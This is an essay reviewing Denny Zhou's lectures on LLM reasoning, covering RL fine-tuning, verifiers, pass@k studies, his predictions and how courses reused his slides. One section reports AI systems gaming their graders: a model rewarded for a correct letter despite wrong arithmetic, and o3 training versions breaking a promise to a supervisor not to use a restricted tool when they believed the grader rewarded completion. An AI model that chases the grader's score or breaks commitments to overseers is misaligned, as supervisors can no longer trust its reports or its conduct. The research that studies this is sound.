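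In one example from ReFT, a multiple-choice question asks for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm. The model miscalculated the product and got 172, which was not among the options, but still picked the option for the correct answer, 198. The verifier checked only the letter, so it gave full reward. On multiple-choice questions answered in words, Galactica scored 58.1% with both ReFT and SFT. When Luong and colleagues removed the options and asked for the number, ReFT led by 45.2% to 40.1%. The problem goes beyond multiple choice. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that a reader can check the reasoning or that the answer depends on it.

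Mathematical proof is close to the ideal case because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. A theorem can have many correct proofs, and Lean accepts any of them, so a verifier does not need a single expected answer.

Zhou asked the audience to tell him if anyone had found a reinforcement learning algorithm that was significantly better than the rest. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six of these algorithms and compared each trained model's accuracy on one attempt with the share of problems the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. The trained models all fell short by similar amounts, from 42.6 to 43.9 points. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), PPO and GRPO also scored almost the same on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with 0.567 and 0.575.

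Zhou's ranking of the verifier above the algorithm is sound for short math problems, but agents that search for information are a counterexample. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), GRPO training often collapsed, while PPO and REINFORCE remained stable and REINFORCE was the most accurate. The choice of algorithm can therefore determine whether training works, even with the same verifier.

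Zhou's other priority was length. Citing the circuit theorem, he told the class to scale the chain of thought, and said that they didn't have to scale the model's size. The theorem is about what some set of weights could compute, though, and training has to find those weights. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested this in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It fits performance *r* to the computation *C* spent on RL:

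*r* = *r*₀ + (*A* − *r*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *r*₀ is the starting level, *A* the ceiling, *B* the efficiency of training, and *C*_mid the point at which half the gain is reached. Longer responses raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. Model size had the most impact, according to the summary in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). A large mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, overtook an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL computation. That figure excludes the computation used to pretrain the larger model. Even so, length and size both help, and these results give no reason to rank length above size.

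### Whether RL adds ability

Zhou said that a pretrained model's possible outputs already include correct reasoning and that training makes it the most likely output. If RL only reorders these outputs, the base model should catch up with the RL-trained model when it gets enough attempts, which researchers can test.

Yue and colleagues ran this test with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The RL-trained models scored higher on a single attempt, but their base models scored higher when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

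With so many attempts, a model can also guess the right answer. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one chain of thought was correct. Lucky guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the base model's results on GSM8K, though the check covered few problems.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the source of RL's accuracy gain. RL had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Letting the base model write the solutions, but inserting the RL model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed (about 4% of positions), recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35%, which resembles the effect of a different first token in chain-of-thought decoding.

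But without the RL model, a sampling method that favours the base model's more probable solutions brought no consistent gain on AIME over greedy decoding. The base model could write most of a good solution but needed the RL model at the points where the solution could go wrong. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same sparse pattern of changes for models trained with GRPO, PPO and RLOO.

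The replies to Yue and colleagues dispute that RL can never take a model further than its base model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL improves small steps the model can already do, and that these combine into solutions the base model did not produce. This is plausible because gains on each step compound. If a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Whether this is called a new ability or a more reliable old one, it makes a large difference to anyone using the model.

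Problems that the model never solves in training are a harder obstacle, because every response scores zero and there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this limit for standard RL and argues that a curriculum can supply the missing structure. The evidence fits Zhou's account of RL as reshaping a distribution, at least for the small and medium-sized models in these studies, but it does not establish a permanent limit.

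### Tasks without a checkable answer, and pleasing the grader

Zhou said one drawback of RL fine-tuning is that not all tasks can be checked automatically. A student offered creative writing as an example, and Zhou added everyday programming, where design and readability matter as well as the result. He wished researchers would spend less time on new algorithms and more on such tasks.

A year later, *SARL* (2026) still described a "bottleneck of verifiability" and proposed rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead of its answer. Other methods reward the model's own confidence. These signals don't need an answer key, but a well-structured or confident response can still be wrong. Developers had also long trained chat models with reward models, which are networks that learn to predict human preferences. RL can therefore run on almost any task, but outside mathematics and code,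 developers lack a score they can trust.

An unreliable score creates a further problem, because the model may learn to pursue the score itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the process that scores the model) rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

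In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its coding task without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it predicted the grader would favor. A comparison of coding styles showed a similar trend, so the effect extended beyond promises. These were unreleased training versions, and the released o3 may behave differently.

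This complicates the principle of directly optimising what we want. Training optimises a verifier's score, and a model whose goal is to satisfy the grader can score as well as one whose goal is to do the task. A more reliable verifier closes some of the gap between the score and what we want. But as Højmark and colleagues note in OpenAI's account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), even a perfect grader would not determine how the model behaves where nobody is grading.

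### The 2025 puzzle, and learning against search

To show what RL could do, Zhou used the puzzle of making 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, which Gemini 2.0 got wrong by leaving out 6. He had made up the puzzle to be sure it was not in the training data, and had not noticed that 2025 is 45 squared, a hint the model found. To Zhou, this showed the beauty of LLM reasoning, which, unlike classic AI, does not depend on exhaustive search. He called the puzzle much harder than the game of 24, which earlier researchers had solved by combining prompting with search.

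The slide's answer, (10 × 4 + 5) × (9 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1), is close to a valid one. Simply adding the missing 6 to the second bracket would make it 51 and the product 2295. The first bracket was fine. The seven numbers left over, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9, add up to 36, so the second bracket needs 9 more. Multiplying 3 by 6 instead of adding them gives exactly that:

(10 × 4 + 5) × (3 × 6 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1) = 45 × 45 = 2025

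The model did not solve the puzzle, so the example cannot support the claim that learning suffices without search. One wrong answer from a December 2024 model does not refute the claim either. The model's idea was good, but its answer failed a condition that a few lines of code could have checked. The slide therefore better supports Zhou's point about verifiers.

Richard Sutton, an RL pioneer whom Zhou quoted several times, had named learning and search as the two methods that scale. Zhou kept only learning. When a student asked why, Zhou said that people who build models do not need to think about search, but a finished model can use it as a tool, for example by writing a Python program. He also acknowledged that search can give higher accuracy, and said the choice depends on whether one wants intelligence or just search.

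This division of labour is reasonable, but it understates the role of search in training. RL fine-tuning searches for good solutions, guided by what the model has already learned. It samples many solutions, tests them and reinforces those that pass.

### What changed between the decks

| | September 2023 | April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and people | "like teaching kids" | "like humans" | "They are not humans!" |
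| Prompting | The main result | Still central, but no longer necessary | "actually weird" |
| Scaling | "Scaling up!" | No slide | More SFT data "does not help much"; scale output length |
| Limits | No slide | Distraction, self-correction, order of statements | Tasks without automatic checks |

Zhou's 2023 and 2025 statements on scaling can both be true, despite the apparent reversal, because the first was about larger models and more pretraining text and the second was about collecting more human solutions. Zhou's use of comparisons with people changed more. In 2023, Zhou used a comparison with children to explain why a worked example helps. By 2025, Zhou explained the same effect by probabilities and used the comparison with people to make prompting look odd.

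Zhou's original goal, AI that learns from only a few examples, appears in the early decks but not in the 2025 deck. The GSM8K record of 2023 needed eight examples. ReFT, by contrast, trained on nearly 7,500 GSM8K questions for up to 300 rounds. With RL, people don't have to write solutions, but they still need many problems with known answers.

Zhou kept much else, including the last-letter task, the 2017 DeepMind paper as the starting point, and the vote over sampled answers, which he justified using probability. In 2023 he said that researchers had discovered chain of thought rather than designed it, and in 2025 that pretrained models are "ready to reason". The verifier also has a precedent in his 2024 conclusion that self-correction needs outside feedback, which RL fine-tuning moves into training.

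## What Zhou told audiences about AI's future, and how the talks were received

Zhou made few predictions in the lectures themselves. Most of what he said about AI's future came in asides, answers to questions, and an interview after his Harvard talk in September 2023.

### Driverless cars

At Harvard, Zhou was not convinced that AI would meet society's expectations. He said some people might say superintelligence was five or ten years away, but "I just want to see a self-driving car coming in 10 years", and he could not imagine even that. He told The Harvard Crimson that self-driving technology would be "very difficult to scale up" because developers would need training data from each city. People who can drive in one city have no trouble in another, and Zhou thought human intelligence was still ahead of AI.

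Taken literally, the forecast failed within a year. By May 2024 Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and EVMagz reports a later company figure of 500,000 across ten US cities. In September 2026 Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The regulator's data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California alone that month, or about 357,000 a week (discussed in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

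Zhou may have meant something more ambitious, a car that can go wherever a human driver can. That forecast runs until 2033, and no existing service disproves it yet. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) notes that Waymo doesn't cover the whole of any city it operates in. But the covered areas are growing quickly. Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) reports that in late October Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles in five markets, to open within a week.

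The reason Zhou gave was partly right, because Waymo still prepares for each city separately. Every deployment starts with a map that the cars use to track their location, according to Wessling (2025), in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*. Waymo announced the start of driving in San Diego on 3 November 2025 and took its first public riders there ten months later. Munich will take longer, and The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* gives late 2027 as the date for the service. Waymo's specialists are to drive there manually to map the streets and collect data on what InsideEVs calls the city's "distinct driving conditions".

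But Waymo evidently brings a system that can already drive to each new city and checks what carries over, rather than training a new one. Two months after the Harvard talk, Waymo (2023) described how it enters a new place. Specialists first drive the cars manually, then supervise while the cars drive themselves, and engineers use a virtual replica of the area to measure how well the system generalises. The preparation takes months, but it hasn't stopped the expansion. In February 2026, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) counted only six metropolitan areas where Waymo was already carrying passengers.

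Weather is a harder test of Zhou's comparison with people. Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, previously the coldest Waymo city, gets less than five. Waymo did not say whether its cars would drive in snow. A person who learned to drive in Tampa might also hesitate to drive in it, so the difference between people and machines here is smaller than Zhou made it sound, but it still exists.

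### Code, benchmarks and useful products

In the CS25 lecture, Zhou said it would be very challenging for AI to solve coding within a few years, as some people expected. He thought they were talking about competitive programming, where a program either passes the tests or fails them. In everyday work, programmers also care about design, readability and collaboration with colleagues, none of which has a single right answer.

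Nineteen months later, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, but it is much less reliable by the standard Zhou had in mind. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written software changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. The best score in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) was 49.1%.

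The two facts are compatible because an engineer at a lab can reject a bad change, ask for another and settle the design personally, so a model can write most of the code without being trusted to work alone. Zhou was right that passing tests is only part of programming. However, the few years he was sceptical about are not over, and a score near 50% does not indicate a permanent barrier. FrontierCode also weakens his reason for expecting trouble, since it turns a maintainer's judgement into something developers can measure and try to improve.

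Zhou had always been more hopeful about AI as an assistant. At Harvard he expected larger models to improve the experience of using software, make the world "more productive" and help people write code, which they now do.

At the end of the CS25 lecture, Zhou also predicted that all benchmarks would soon be saturated, meaning that the best models would score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. He told the class that PaLM 2 with self-consistency had already reached 92% on GSM8K, his favourite benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, a later and harder test made up of abstract puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to the test's organisers, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Zhou was therefore right about the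 direction and speed of progress, but "all" was too strong, because researchers keep building new tests and FrontierCode 2.0 is still far from saturated.

For this reason, Zhou used his last slide on future breakthroughs to ask researchers to "build real applications rather than solving benchmarks", and in the discussion afterwards he asked for "real killer applications". He wasn't sure whether anyone really needed AI or whether people used it just for fun, though he vouched for one use, programming.

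More than a billion people now use AI, but that total includes everyone who uses it for fun, so it doesn't answer Zhou's question about need. The labs' dependence on AI for their own code is better evidence, but coding was the one use Zhou had already accepted, so it is weaker evidence that chatbots have become necessary to anyone else.

### AGI and the return of winter

The last CS25 question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The questioner asked what skills children should develop to have a chance if AGI arrived in two to five years and automated 90% of jobs. Zhou called this a big question and asked who thought AGI would come in five years. The questioner named *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

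Zhou replied that at an ICLR workshop the year before, probably the one on reliable and responsible foundation models, someone had asked the panel what would be the scariest thing in the next few years. Other panellists talked about the risks of AI. Zhou answered that winter would come back and he would lose his job. An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest collapse after the technology disappoints, as has happened more than once.

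It was a joke, and it does not show what Zhou thinks about the risks the others raised. He then said more seriously that he saw many limitations in the current approach, but he did not list them. He went on to express the doubts about applications and said, "We should be fine." The session ran out of time there. Zhou had given no date for AGI and no advice about children.

He had also joked about AGI earlier in the lecture. He illustrated fine-tuning with the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", which he said many people on social media considered a good test of whether AGI had arrived.

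No AI winter had come by December 2026. Zhou had left Google by then, but reportedly to work at Meta, so the second half of the prediction had not come true in the way he described. The questioner's forecast cannot be judged yet, because two to five years from the lecture is between April 2027 and April 2030.

### Questions from the CS25 audience

The other questions were more technical. One listener asked whether a model's confidence is a good indicator of hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), and whether there were better measures than the average log-probability of the output tokens. Zhou said it was a good indicator, citing as evidence that a model's confidence in its final answer jumps after it has written out its reasoning. He did not suggest a better measure.

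This evidence comes mainly from problems with short answers, and it does not transfer easily to statements of fact. A model might divide its probability between "Britain" and "the UK" and be right with either. It might also give a high probability to a popular myth because its training text repeats it. Earlier in the lecture, Zhou had advised people who care about uncertainty to sample several answers and check how far they agree. Sampling would handle the two names for Britain if someone counts them as one answer, but all the samples could still repeat the myth.

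Jia (2025), a reader of the lecture, was also less sure than Zhou. In *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jia warns that confidence is a poor guide on hard or unusual questions, where people most need one. Jia gives no measurements for this, so the disagreement remains open.

Zhou had no real answer to the student who doubted that sampling is pointless when a model writes no steps. He said that nobody yet understands how training reshapes a model's distribution. But the student's objection holds whatever training does. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses evenly among ten endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, only one ending is possible, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Picking the most likely token at each position leads to one of the 6% answers. In a hundred samples, the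 answer starting with B would appear about 40 times, far more often than any other.

Another student asked how to separate the reasoning from the answer when the answer is a program. Zhou conceded that this is harder and said it was why people who work on RL fine-tuning mostly talk about math and competitive programming. He said that in general one has to write a careful parser, code that finds the answer in the text.

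A parser can find a program, but voting also requires deciding when two answers are the same. Two programs can sort a list correctly without having a line in common. Slides for a Princeton course, *Reasoning with LLMs* (2026), mention running the programs and comparing what they do. The slides also report that universal self-consistency, in which the model itself picks the most consistent response, matches ordinary voting on math and coding without extracting answers or running code. Zhou had presented that method a few minutes earlier, and it would have been a better reply than the one he gave.

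The same student asked what to do when a problem is so hard that the right answer is one the model is less confident in. Zhou agreed that this can happen. He said that self-consistency isn't perfect, and that if it were, everything would be done.

During the lecture, someone proposed putting the same question to several models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, and choosing the most consistent result. Zhou compared this to a random forest, a classic method of combining the predictions of many decision trees. He said the procedure is the same as in self-consistency, but the mathematics is not quite the same. Self-consistency estimates which answer has the highest probability under one model, whereas a vote among models has no single distribution to estimate. Such a vote helps when the models make different mistakes.

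Zhou also asked the class whether it would make sense to have a model write five answers in one response instead of sampling it five times. He didn't spell out the answer, but referred the class to the principle of choosing the answer with the highest total probability. By that principle, writing five answers in one response is a poor substitute for sampling. Each answer is influenced by the ones before it, so the model may repeat an earlier answer or avoid it, and the number of times an answer appears no longer estimates its probability.

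### What courses and readers took from the talks

Zhou ended the CS25 lecture with a line he attributed to Richard Feynman, that the truth always turns out to be simpler than you thought. He complained that many academic papers make things complicated and said he had kept the talk as simple as possible. Its simplicity made the material easy to reuse, and other lecturers reused it, sometimes almost word for word.

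The size of the audience is harder to establish. According to Stanford's *CS25* page, the course has "millions of total views on YouTube", but that figure covers the whole lecture series, which has also featured Geoffrey Hinton and Andrej Karpathy.

*Teaching LLMs to Reason and Reasoning LLMs* (Lau, 2025), used in the Hong Kong course of spring 2025, adapted slides from Zhou's older Berkeley, Taiwan and Harvard–Yale talks, among other sources. Students saw the last-letter task, the claim that people learn from few examples because they can reason, and the remark that one worked example is enough for a model, "like Humans!" That same spring, however, Zhou was telling his Stanford class that LLMs are not humans.

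Lau also included the three failures from April 2024, in which irrelevant sentences, reordered premises and self-review lowered accuracy. He went further than Zhou, presenting them as signs that models merely match patterns and are "not really 'reasoning'". This is closer to a criticism of the talks' main claim than a summary of it.

The 2025 lecture spread in a similar way. *Large Reasoning Models*, a seminar presentation from that October (Qu, 2025), repeats Zhou's definition, the last-letter example and the apples problem. Princeton's spring 2026 slides, which credit Zhou and his colleague Xinyun Chen, repeat the definition, the explanation of RL fine-tuning, and Zhou's verdict that supervised fine-tuning "does not generalize well" and that scaling it "does not help much". The slide with this verdict gives no figures, so students received a summary of one team's experience in 2021 as a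 general fact about the method.

Princeton's course differed from Zhou on search. He had used the game of 24 as an example of a puzzle that models no longer need search to solve. The Princeton slides use the same game to show that a tree search, in which the model proposes and scores partial solutions, makes better use of a given number of tokens than a plain chain of thought. The slides' summary recommends this kind of search when the model is good at judging its own work.

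In 2026, Po presented Zhou's definition at City University of Hong Kong in *Reasoning LLMs*, under the heading "The Hidden Computation", an odd label for a definition about text that the model writes out. On the last slide, Po describes reasoning models as systems that "predict the next thought". Zhou had avoided that kind of phrase by insisting that LLMs are just probabilistic models.

Readers' write-ups also changed Zhou's definition of reasoning. Jia repeats the definition, then explains it as step-by-step work that improves the final answer. Zhou's definition doesn't require improvement, and adding that requirement would exclude a chain of thought that leads the model to a wrong answer. Jia also copies the inaccurate phrase "constant-size transformer" from Zhou's slide. Another compilation, *Lessons from Denny Zhou*, begins with the argument about learning from few demonstrations, which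 Zhou had dropped from the 2025 lecture.
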